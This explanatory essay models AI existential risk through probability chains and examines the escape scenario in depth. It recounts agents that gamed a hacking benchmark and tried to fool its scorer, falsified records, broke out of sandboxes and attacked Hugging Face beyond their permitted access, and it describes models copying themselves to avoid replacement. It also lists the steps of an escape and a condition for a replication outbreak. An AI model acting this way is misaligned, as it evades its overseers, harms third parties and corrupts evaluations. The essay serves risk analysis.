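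| | Escape scenario | Handover scenario |
|---|---|---|
| First step | The AI breaks out: 0.5 | Companies put AIs in charge: 0.4 |
| Second step | It quickly becomes superintelligent: 0.2 | Society becomes too dependent on AIs to remove them: 0.5 |
| Third step | It takes control and causes a catastrophe: 0.5 | The AIs turn against people and cause a catastrophe: 0.5 |
| All three steps | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10 |

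Given misaligned goals, the probability that at least one scenario happens is

1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.145

Multiplying by the probability of misaligned goals gives 0.3 × 0.145 = 0.0435, or about 4.4%.

This calculation assumes that the scenarios are independent once the goals are misaligned, which is probably not exactly true. For instance, an escaped AI that takes over early would cut a handover short, while careless oversight would make both scenarios more likely. The error is limited, though. The total is highest, at 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045, if the scenarios never happen together, and lowest, at 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03, if an escape catastrophe happens only in worlds that also have a handover catastrophe.

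Misaligned goals are a common cause, and an analyst who forgets this will underestimate the chance of both scenarios happening. The correct figure is

0.3 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0015

Unconditionally, the escape scenario has probability 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 and the handover scenario has probability 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03. Multiplying these as if the scenarios were independent gives 0.00045, less than a third of the correct figure.

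The same mistake raises the total only slightly, from 0.0435 to 0.0446. It matters more when new evidence arrives. In the example, only an AI with misaligned goals breaks out, so a break-out shows that goals are misaligned. The probability of a handover catastrophe should then rise from 0.03 to 0.10, even though the break-out happened in a different scenario.

Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found that most current models of AI risk assume that the steps in a scenario are independent, and rarely justify this. An AI that is good at writing malicious software, for example, is probably also good at hiding it, so success at the first step makes success at the second more likely. One reason to keep a model small is that modelling every such link soon becomes impractical. Five estimates form 10 pairs that might be related, and ten form 45.

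The example still lacks handovers that go wrong without misaligned goals. AIs that pursue exactly the goals people gave them could run a region's food supply and then all fail at once because of a shared fault. Suppose this kind of catastrophe has probability 0.02 in the 70% of cases where goals are not misaligned. It adds 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014, which brings the total to

0.0435 + 0.014 = 0.0575

If *m* is the probability of misaligned goals, the total is 0.02 + 0.125*m*, which rises from 3.3% when *m* is 0.1 to 9.5% when *m* is 0.6. Ruling out the escape scenario would reduce the total from 5.75% to 4.4%, leaving more than three quarters of the risk. An analyst could also use the formula to test a safeguard by changing the figures it affects.

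### Do long chains give answers that are too low?

The best-known chain of this kind comes from Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published the figures in 2021. They concern AIs that make plans, understand how gaining power would help them, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power. Each premise has a deadline of 2070 and assumes that the ones above it are true.

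| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such AIs becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Building ones that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of those in use seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
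| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |

A sixth premise, that this loss of power would be an existential catastrophe, lowers the result to about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The 65% for building such AIs at all now looks like the most outdated figure in the table. Raising it to 95%, which the progress since 2021 would justify, without changing the others increases the product of the first five premises only to 7.9%.

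Critics of AI risk arguments see a chain like this as a reason for calm. The writer of the blog Bentham's Bulldog makes this argument in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Max Harms, another MIRI researcher, sets out the reviewer's figures in a rebuttal. The reviewer gives a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents, a 30% chance that ordinary training leaves them dangerously misaligned, a 30% chance that better methods then fail too, a 40% chance that near-misses don't lead people to shut them down, and an 80% chance that they could defeat humanity. The product is 2.6%. Even five steps at 90% each would give only 59%.

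The reviewer calls 2.6% insanely high for a risk of this kind, so both sides agree the risk is worth worrying about. The reviewer adds that people often make the opposite mistake, the conjunction fallacy, by not multiplying together the probabilities of everything a story requires.

Soares objected to this method in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), arguing that people who want to seem reasonable choose middling probabilities for each step. If every step gets about 50%, three steps give about 12.5% and six give about 1.6%, whatever the subject. MIRI researchers call this the multiple-stage fallacy. Soares tested it on his own beliefs and got 77% with a three-step version of the argument, then 69% with Carlsmith's six steps.

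There are really two separate errors here. The first is multiplying unconditional probabilities. In the invented example, the overall probability of a break-out is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The probability of a break-out followed by superintelligence is 0.03, and the probability of the full escape catastrophe is 0.015. An analyst who estimated each event separately and then multiplied would get

0.3 × 0.15 × 0.03 × 0.015 ≈ 0.00002

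That is about 740 times too low, because each figure already includes the difficulty of all the earlier steps.

The error is usually subtler in practice. The reviewer's figures are meant to be conditional, but Harms doubts that they change enough from one stage to the next. If ordinary training has failed to align an AI, the problem is probably harder than it looked, so better methods should also seem less likely to work. If the reviewer raised the chance that those methods fail from 30% to 60%, the final estimate would double to 5.2%.

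The second error is splitting a step into smaller ones. Suppose an analyst divides the break-out into five parts: find a flaw, exploit it, reach a network, copy the AI's files and find a computer to run them. Giving each part 80% lowers the estimate for the break-out from 50% to 33%, although nothing about the laboratory has changed. To keep the original estimate, the five figures would have to average about 87%. The analyst can check for this error by estimating the whole step directly and comparing the result with the product of the parts.

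Splitting a question into parts can also make catastrophe look more likely. Harms imagines asking whether humanity survives superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a hundred years. A 99% chance of survival each year makes the yearly risk look modest, but it gives a 63% chance of doom within the century.

Carlsmith had anticipated much of this criticism. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* warns that people may fail to update on earlier premises and that adding premises tends to lower the estimate. It also acknowledges that the result is a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false. But using fewer premises can hide how many things an argument depends on. In the exchange with Soares, Carlsmith gave the example of predicting that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark eats them. All of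 these events must happen for the prediction to come true, so treating them as one step would not make it more likely.

Soares's figures suggest that the number of steps explains little of his disagreement with Carlsmith. Going from three steps to six lowered Soares's estimate by eight percentage points, while the gap between his estimate and Carlsmith's was more than seventy. The rest comes from their beliefs about the premises, especially how hard alignment is and whether people would react to early disasters. Carlsmith thought that a rogue AI that killed 50 million people would provoke research bans and intense international cooperation. Soares expected AI to pass through the range of ability in which it could do that much damage and still lose too quickly for this to happen.

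*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes. Conclusions typically rested on four to seven premises, with an average of 5.85 for pessimistic conclusions and 5.47 for optimistic ones. Counting premises would not settle who is right, because many premises are undisputed facts.

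### When is ruin disjunctive?

*AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (Soares, 2022) reverses the critics' reasoning by arguing that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. There must be a workable way to use advanced AI safely, and a leading organisation must adopt it and have enough time. Researchers must solve alignment. The first organisation to get there must tell real solutions from fake ones and prevent leaks. If failing at any one of these is enough for ruin, then ruin is disjunctive. Soares puts its probability above 90%.

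The arithmetic is valid, but it has the same weakness as the critics' chain. Someone who gives middling probabilities to six requirements for survival will conclude that ruin is about 98% likely. Soares concedes that the requirements are correlated, because a civilisation able to meet one is more likely to meet the others, and that success in one area can make up for failure in another. The chance of survival is therefore higher than the product of the six probabilities. Soares remains pessimistic because he attributes the correlation to humanity's general competence, and the response to COVID-19 suggested to him that this was low.

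The argument also depends on whether survival really needs everything on the list. In 2021 Soares had offered a short illustration with three requirements: at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% gave a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that people might survive without all three. Suppose, as an invented figure, that they have a 30% chance when at least one is missing. Survival then has probability

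0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3 ≈ 0.46

The estimate has doubled without any change to the three original figures.

A commenter on the 2022 post, titotal, noticed another missing step. Soares treats it as nearly certain that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity but does not include this among his premises. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence is easy for machines to surpass, as their rapid rise in Go suggests. That is a reason to assign the step a high probability, but the step still belongs in the calculation.

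The critics are right that each added detail makes a single scenario less likely. In the invented example, the escape scenario has a probability of 1.5%, and specifying the day of the escape and the security flaw the AI used would lower it further. Soares is right when the question is whether any catastrophe happens and there are several real alternatives.

Many arguments fall between these cases because their alternatives share a requirement. Suppose the analyst added eight more scenarios to the example, each with a probability of 0.10 given misaligned goals and independent of the others under that condition. The chance of at least one scenario under misaligned goals would rise from 0.145 to about 0.63. Multiplying by 0.3, the probability of misaligned goals, gives about 0.19. However many such scenarios the analyst added, this part of the total could not exceed 0.3, because they all need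 misaligned goals. Evidence about misaligned goals can therefore do more to support an argument that catastrophe is likely than another escape scenario can. Only routes that don't need misaligned goals, such as the shared fault in the food supply, can take the total past 0.3.

Soares recommends writing a chain for survival as well as one for catastrophe and then reconciling the two. If an analyst's catastrophe chain gives 5% and the survival chain gives 30%, 65% is unaccounted for, so at least one chain omits something important. Jackson and colleagues go further and recommend keeping several models with different structures. The models may give different estimates of the risk but the same answer about which measures would reduce it most, and that may be enough for a decision-maker.

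### How experts divide the probability between scenarios

Few surveys have asked experts to compare whole scenarios. One that did is *Existential Risks from AI: A Survey of Expert Opinion*, which Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett carried out in the early 2020s among leading researchers in AI safety and governance. The respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided 100% among the possible ways it had happened. The average answers, which don't add up exactly because of rounding, were:

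| Scenario | Average share |
|---|---|
| One AI rapidly becomes superintelligent and takes over | 16% |
| Many AIs in wide use seek influence and eventually take over | 16% |
| AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure, and people gradually lose control of the future | 18% |
| War or misuse | 26% |
| Other | 25% |

The first row is close to the escape scenario and the third is close to the handover scenario. The second shares the handover scenario's early steps, because people choose to put those AIs to work. These researchers therefore gave the slower routes about twice the weight of the sudden one, at a time when the sudden one dominated public argument. No scenario had a majority, and the "other" category was larger than any of the three takeover scenarios, though some of the answers under "other" were variations on those three.

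If the averages are roughly right, an analyst who models only escape and handover covers about half of the existential risk from AI. The 5.75% in the invented example would then be too low as an estimate of the total risk, even if every figure in the example were correct. To estimate the total, the analyst would need to add separate branches for war and misuse.

These shares are old, and the newer figures are mostly totals that don't separate the scenarios. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) reports that, before the event, the audience put the probability of AI causing extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers answered a similar question, with a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, and the question it answered was worded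 slightly differently, so the gap does not show that opinion moved that far in three years.

Well-known experts differ even more. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates from about 0% for Yann LeCun, through about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton, to almost 100% for Yudkowsky. It then offers, as rough guesses, sets of component probabilities that reproduce these estimates. Such a set shows what someone might have to believe to hold a given view, but it provides no evidence for the view, because the components were chosen to match the estimate. The paper also cites Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, which found that experts disagree partly because some have had more exposure than others to the main ideas in AI safety.

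A single total also hides disagreements that affect what people would do. Two people may both say 10%, but one may be thinking of an AI escaping from a laboratory next year and the other of companies and governments that can no longer run without AI in 2060. They would want to spend money on different things.

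## Could an AI escape and stay free?

The invented example gave a misaligned AI a 50% chance of breaking out. For the rest of the escape scenario to happen, the AI must still be running weeks later on machines its developers can't switch off, so getting out of a test environment for an afternoon isn't enough. This takes six steps, and an assessor can look for evidence on each.

| Step | What would count as evidence | What falls short |
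|---|---|---|
| A motive to leave | The AI tries to keep running, or to get beyond its developers' reach, when its task gives it no reason to | It crosses a boundary to finish a task |
| A way out | It gets past real defences | It solves an exercise with a planted weakness |
| Going unnoticed | People who are looking for it don't find it | Nobody is looking, or people see it and do nothing |
| Keeping a copy running elsewhere | A complete copy works on a machine outside the developers' control | The AI stays on its developers' machines and sends commands to others |
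| Paying for computing | It earns or steals enough computing to run for months | It uses up a budget that its developers gave it |
| Surviving a search | Copies still run after people have tried to remove them all | It comes back because its developers restart it |

Not every escape needs all six. If a criminal steals a model and sets it loose, the AI needs no motive of its own.

### The Hugging Face incident

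The best-documented case comes from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent (an AI that works through many steps on its own) a piece of software with a known weakness. The agent has to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden string, the "flag". OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. It had switched off the filters that stop its public models from hacking, to see the most that the models could do.

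Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of them. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found a shared internal service where they could exchange messages, left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own commands on 41 of its production servers and took private code and data.

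OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates AI models, and two of its staff wrote the report with one person from the AI safety group Redwood Research. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

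The trouble had started two months earlier, as OpenAI's technical report sets out.

| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | Who noticed, and what followed |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left one another notes during training; some reached the internet | An OpenAI team saw both, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp their significance |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the shared service | A monitoring tool raised an alert; staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
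| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI discovered the takeover and rebuilt the service, which also erased the message board |
| 7–8 July | Built a new board and got back onto the internet | OpenAI had just restarted the tests and did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July |
| 13–19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own research systems and gained administrator control of a cluster | An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate; on 20 July it connected its agents with the breach, and on 21 July it said so publicly |

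OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. People at the company had seen part of the problem in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the breach, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

Several limits affect how far the outside investigation's findings can be relied on. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period covered as 7 to 13 July. The period formally began on 26 June, but almost all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the May incidents, the later attack on OpenAI's systems, the state of the safeguards or the origin of the behaviour in training. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and could not run the main model themselves. OpenAI could remove non-public information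 from their report, though METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions without a note saying so.

The investigators also had some 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, do most of the reading. It made mistakes that took them some time to catch, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable, because the investigators could trace messages to the agents that wrote them, but the findings about the agents' goals are less so.

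### Why the agents left

OpenAI says the agents were looking for answers to the test. But METR found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face hoped to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their flags.

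METR had an AI sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, with more than one reason allowed per agent. It tagged 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of other attempts, 66 as seeking wider access and 21 as trying to help other agents. None of the categories was about staying in operation or getting away from OpenAI, but the investigators had no time to check the sorting carefully.

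Some of the agents' behaviour is evidence against a survival motive. Many ran experiments that were likely to end their runs, because the results would help the others. One went ahead after another agent asked it to accept "permadeath". Another wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget, but apparently decided to throw it away anyway.

That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a single run may be the wrong thing to count. If copies with the same goals count as one AI, that AI could let any number of runs end as long as others continued its work. Agents near the end of their budgets passed their notes to successors, and some left scripts that would report back after they had stopped. But the work they passed on was research into cheating on a test, which would be useless once the test was over.

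Staged experiments provide better evidence of a survival motive. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites two. In one, from 2025, more than half of the models tried to copy themselves when they came under operational pressure and had access to suitable machines. In the other, from 2024, models that expected to be replaced sometimes tried to copy themselves to another server. So the motive can appear when experimenters create a threat. In July, more than a thousand agents had internet access and plenty of time, and the investigation found no sign of the motive.

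### Getting out and being seen

The incident is strong evidence for the second step, finding a way out. The defences were real, nobody had planted the flaws, and the software's makers hadn't known about some of them. Agents also got out repeatedly, including two days after OpenAI had repaired the service. The main reservation is that the isolation was never complete, because the sandboxes could reach a service that could reach the internet. Agents would have found it much harder to get out of machines with no connection at all.

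Newer models are better at this kind of work. On 1 December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is a simulated corporate network, the hardest the institute had built by then, with stronger security than its earlier one and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models compromised it without human help in every completed run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

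Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) tested the model under conditions that favoured the attacker. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, the quickest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

Zero Energy tests breaking into a network rather than out of one, but the skills overlap heavily, and an escaped AI would have to break into other people's computers if it couldn't rent any. It is less clear how far the result carries over to the best-defended systems. OpenAI said before Astra's release that it could not rule out a "Critical" rating, which covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems. But in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, the model did not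 successfully attack a fully hardened target. A laboratory that protects its models to that standard can still reasonably argue that they would not escape.

The agents in the July incident were on the internet for eleven days before OpenAI realised what was happening, even though they made little effort to hide. They crashed a service and filled another company's servers with their activity. They did dodge automated security checks that blocked their next move, and about 7% of the transcripts contain records that agents had falsified, but these were small trials aimed at the scorer. METR found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to deceive people.

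Human oversight failed mostly because people saw only parts of the activity and mistook them for a smaller problem. OpenAI says the automatic reviewer it offers with its coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. METR searched for agents that had alerted a human and found none, though between three and six had considered it.

In Irregular's tests, concealment appears to be lagging behind the other skills. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it scored 52% on evading detection, compared with Sol's 51%. An assessor should therefore not raise the estimate for this step just because the models have become better at hacking.

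### Copies that run elsewhere

To run on its own, an escaped AI needs its weights, the large files of numbers that make up a trained model. OpenAI's chronology of the incident contains no case of an agent copying them out. The agents could store files and run commands elsewhere on the internet, but the models ran on OpenAI's servers throughout. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, for reasons METR couldn't establish. The attack lost its main coordinators, but a copy of the model running outside OpenAI's control could have carried on.

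The best evidence on this step is an experiment by Air and colleagues, published in May 2026 by the research group Palisade. They told an agent to break into a server, copy a model and the software needed to run it onto that server, and start the model. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

Success rates rose quickly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. OpenAI's models went from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4. Qwen3.6-27B, which anyone can download and which runs on a single high-end chip, also reached 33%.

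These figures leave out runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, and if refusals count as failures, its success rate drops to 15%. The servers were also easy targets, each with one deliberate weakness and no further defences. The Claude and GPT models copied a Qwen model because they had no access to their own weights. The experiment therefore didn't test whether a model like GPT-6.2 Astra could get its weights out of its developer's protected storage, which may be the hardest part.

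The copies could make further copies. In one trial, the researchers gave a single instruction to a Qwen model on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States. That copy made another in Finland, which made another in India. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped it.

A chain like this becomes an outbreak only if each copy produces more than one other on average. If *p* is the chance of success against each target, and *n* is the number of targets a copy attacks before someone removes it, the number of copies grows when

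*n* × *p* > 1

In the laboratory, a larger Qwen model succeeded 6% of the time on the third link of a chain. At that rate, each copy would have to attack at least 17 targets, while at 81% it would need to attack only two. The success rate would be lower against ordinary servers, which are better defended, and few servers have the chips that a large model needs. The number of targets a copy attacks, *n*, depends on the defenders, since a copy found within an hour has little time to attack anything.

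Air and colleagues also report that Anthropic has dropped autonomous replication from the list of abilities that trigger its stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI has moved it to a research category where it no longer delays a release. Both companies therefore have less formal reason to test for autonomous replication just as models are getting good at it.

### Paying for computing and surviving a search

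The July agents didn't have to pay for computing because OpenAI supplied it, giving some of them enough to run for days. Several tried to open accounts with Hugging Face, but OpenAI saw no sign that any succeeded, and some attempts failed because the site identified the agents as bots. An AI trying to rent servers would face similar checks and would also need money.

It could steal computing power instead of paying for it, as the copies in the Palisade experiment did. But theft makes the last step harder, because the owner of an expensive machine has good reason to ask why it is busy. Earlier tests treated obtaining resources, running a model on new machines and staying there as separate skills. According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, did well on most of these tests when it had ten tries. Passing the tests separately doesn't show that a model could do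 everything in sequence while people try to stop it.

The incident does not show an AI surviving a determined search. When Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, one of them took the error to mean that the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. A week later, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 message stores and began stopping the tests. OpenAI has not reported any agents that kept running outside its control.

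The agents' habits and leftover material outlasted a clean-up, even though no copy of the agents did. After OpenAI erased the first message board, agents had a new one within about two days, because the company restarted the tests with a model that had picked up the habit in training. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. By 23 July staff had reported that every model in the family was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version still running. It had permission to run and wasn't hiding.

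### Precursor or infrastructure failure?

OpenAI has supported both readings of the incident. Its public summary calls the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world. The technical report, published the same day, describes "an outlier scenario" in which impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents happened to coincide.

On the second reading, the incident was an infrastructure failure that happened with the safeguards turned down. Better isolation would have prevented it, and the protections on OpenAI's public products might have too. In later preliminary tests, models attacked forbidden infrastructure less than 1% as often when they had the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for its coding product.

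That is reassuring about the public products, but an escape scenario starts inside a laboratory, where people test a new model at full strength before anyone has decided how to restrain it. The outlier label is also doubtful. OpenAI admits that, at the scale of its training, it can't easily make sure every task is solvable in the intended way. Training sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems they should have left alone, and they did this more as training went on. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents, across all the major AI companies, of agents violating their developers' or users' intentions. In September the AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra makes unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models did.

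Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, makes the case that the incident was a precursor in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). Compared with the cheating known six months earlier, when single agents edited tests or peeked at answers, Cotra felt the incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Cotra expected that within another six months agents would be capable of keeping a hidden foothold inside an AI company, which would give them a route to power without leaving the company. "Halfway" is hard to interpret without a scale, and Cotra grants that these agents were not trying very hard to be sneaky or to plan far ahead. They still lacked a lasting motive and a copy that people can't remove, which could prove harder to develop than the abilities they had already shown.

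A commenter on Cotra's essay offered a simpler explanation, that the system may just have been trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do that. This is probably right, but it is only weak evidence against the precursor reading, because it fairly describes instrumental convergence, the mechanism that is supposed to drive the escape scenario. The July agents may have had no reason to survive simply because their goal expired with the test. An equally persistent agent with a goal that takes years would have a reason to stay running.

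The invented example needs two changes after the incident. The first is to split the 50% for breaking out in two. For a laboratory that isolates its models as OpenAI did, the chance that capable agents get past the sandbox should now be close to 1. There is much less evidence about whether they would then stay free. With invented figures of 0.95 for getting out and 0.4 for staying free, the chance for the whole step is 0.38. This is lower than the original 50%, even though the incident was bad news, because the original example didn't separate getting out from staying out.

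The second change is that a break-out by agents like July's should raise the estimated probability of a handover catastrophe by less than the break-out in the example did, unless the same habit of cheating also shows up in AIs that run businesses. In the example, a break-out was a sure sign of misaligned goals, so it more than tripled that probability. The July agents were misaligned in the sense that Uuk and colleagues use, since nobody intended them to fool a scorer, but wanting to pass a test is very different from wanting to cut off a region's food supply.

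## Could an escaped AI quickly become superintelligent?

Escaping and surviving on other people's computers does not by itself make an AI more intelligent. In the escape scenario, the AI must also improve enormously within days to months, before anyone removes it. That step had a 20% chance in the invented example. The figure depends both on whether AI can improve itself that fast under any conditions and on whether an escaped AI could do so with the resources it has left.

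### Three sources of rapid gain

An AI could gain power quickly by running more copies of itself (the "hardware overhang" in Sotala's table), thinking faster (the "speed explosion") or improving its own design (the "intelligence explosion").

Extra copies need spare hardware, so this gain can be large but ends when the spare machines are full.

An AI that designs faster chips to run on can then design the next generation sooner. If an AI that thinks at human speed needs two years to design chips that run it twice as fast, it could design the next generation in one year, the one after that in six months, and so on. Designing any number of generations this way would take less than four years in total. But if each generation also takes a year to manufacture, ten generations would take about 14 years. Sotala therefore thought a rapid speed explosion would require automating much of hardware manufacturing.

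An AI can improve its design without a factory if the improvement is in software. An algorithm that needs half as much computing also lets the same chips run twice as many copies, or the same number at up to twice the speed. The extra copies can test more ideas for the next algorithm, and faster copies can design the next chip sooner. An AI in hiding can't easily order a new generation of chips, so it would have to rely mainly on copies and software.

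### When progress speeds up

Whether these gains become an explosion depends on how long each doubling of capability takes compared with the one before. A more capable AI does research faster, which shortens the next doubling. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so the next doubling also takes more work. If each doubling multiplies the speed of research by *s* and the work required by *d*, each doubling takes *q* times as long as the previous one, where

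*q* = *d* / *s*

Progress accelerates if *q* is below 1 and slows if it is above 1. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings, which make the AI about a thousand times as capable, then take:

| *q* | Length of the tenth doubling | Total for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | About a week | 19 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.3 | More than 5 years | 21 years |

With *q* at 0.7, an endless series of doublings would fit into 20 months. No real process can keep doubling forever, so *q* must rise above 1 at some point. Three doublings before then would produce a much better AI, while twenty would produce one about a million times as capable.

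A small change in the assumptions can turn an explosion into steady growth. Suppose each doubling of capability doubles the research labour that the AIs supply, but the next doubling takes 1.4 times as much work. If research needs only labour, *q* is 1.4 / 2 = 0.7. But AI researchers also need computing for experiments. In a simple economic model where labour and computing matter equally, doubling the labour while computing stays fixed multiplies the speed of research by only √2, or about 1.41. Then *q* is 1.4 / 1.41 = 0.99, which is close enough to 1 that growth is roughly steady.

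### The speed-up inside one company

The best evidence on whether the loop has started is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks examining data on Anthropic's models, computing and staff, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The team estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

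The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the team includes models from other laboratories. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

A doubled pace implies that AI is speeding up the researchers themselves by far more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the total:

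1. Capabilities grow through more training computing and through better algorithms. If each supplied half of the old growth and computing grows no faster, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
2. Better algorithms take both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the computing for experiments grows no faster than before, labour must rise by the square of two to three, which is four to nine times.
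3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster. That raises the speed-up needed today to perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimated the speed-up at about twelve times. Cotra, who did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, calls the figure of ten very uncertain.

The doubling does not establish that *q* is below 1 in the sense the escape scenario needs, because Anthropic kept adding computing while it happened. Ideas also keep getting harder to find, so help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR has observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI.) This makes the loop more likely to continue, at least inside a company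 with Anthropic's resources.

### MIRI's case for a rapid path

MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) makes a more general argument for the same expectation. It holds that human level is not a ceiling for AI, so an AI that reaches it probably won't stay there long.

The main precedent for a rapid jump to superintelligence is AI's progress at the board game Go. Within a year, AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. A later system, AlphaGo Zero, started from scratch, studied no human games, and surpassed every human player in three days.

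MIRI then gives reasons to expect something similar in general intelligence. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and computers can have far more working memory than a brain. Developers can redesign a digital mind quickly, and eventually the AI can redesign itself, which creates Good's feedback loop. The human brain is an early and constrained design. The birth canal limited its size, whereas developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips.

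These are good reasons to think that minds well above the human level are possible, but they are much weaker evidence about how quickly an AI could get there. Today's language models already write far faster than people and run on the same fast transistors, yet no intelligence explosion followed when they first did so. Go is also unusually easy for a program to teach itself, because it can play itself millions of times and every game ends with a clear result. To test a new training method, an AI has to run the training, which may take weeks on expensive machines.

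Mathematics is a more recent test. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that in 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, in 2025 one reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in the subject. This supports MIRI's view of how capable AI can become. But the progress took about three years rather than days, and the companies were adding computing, data and researchers throughout.

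### The forecasts of November 2026

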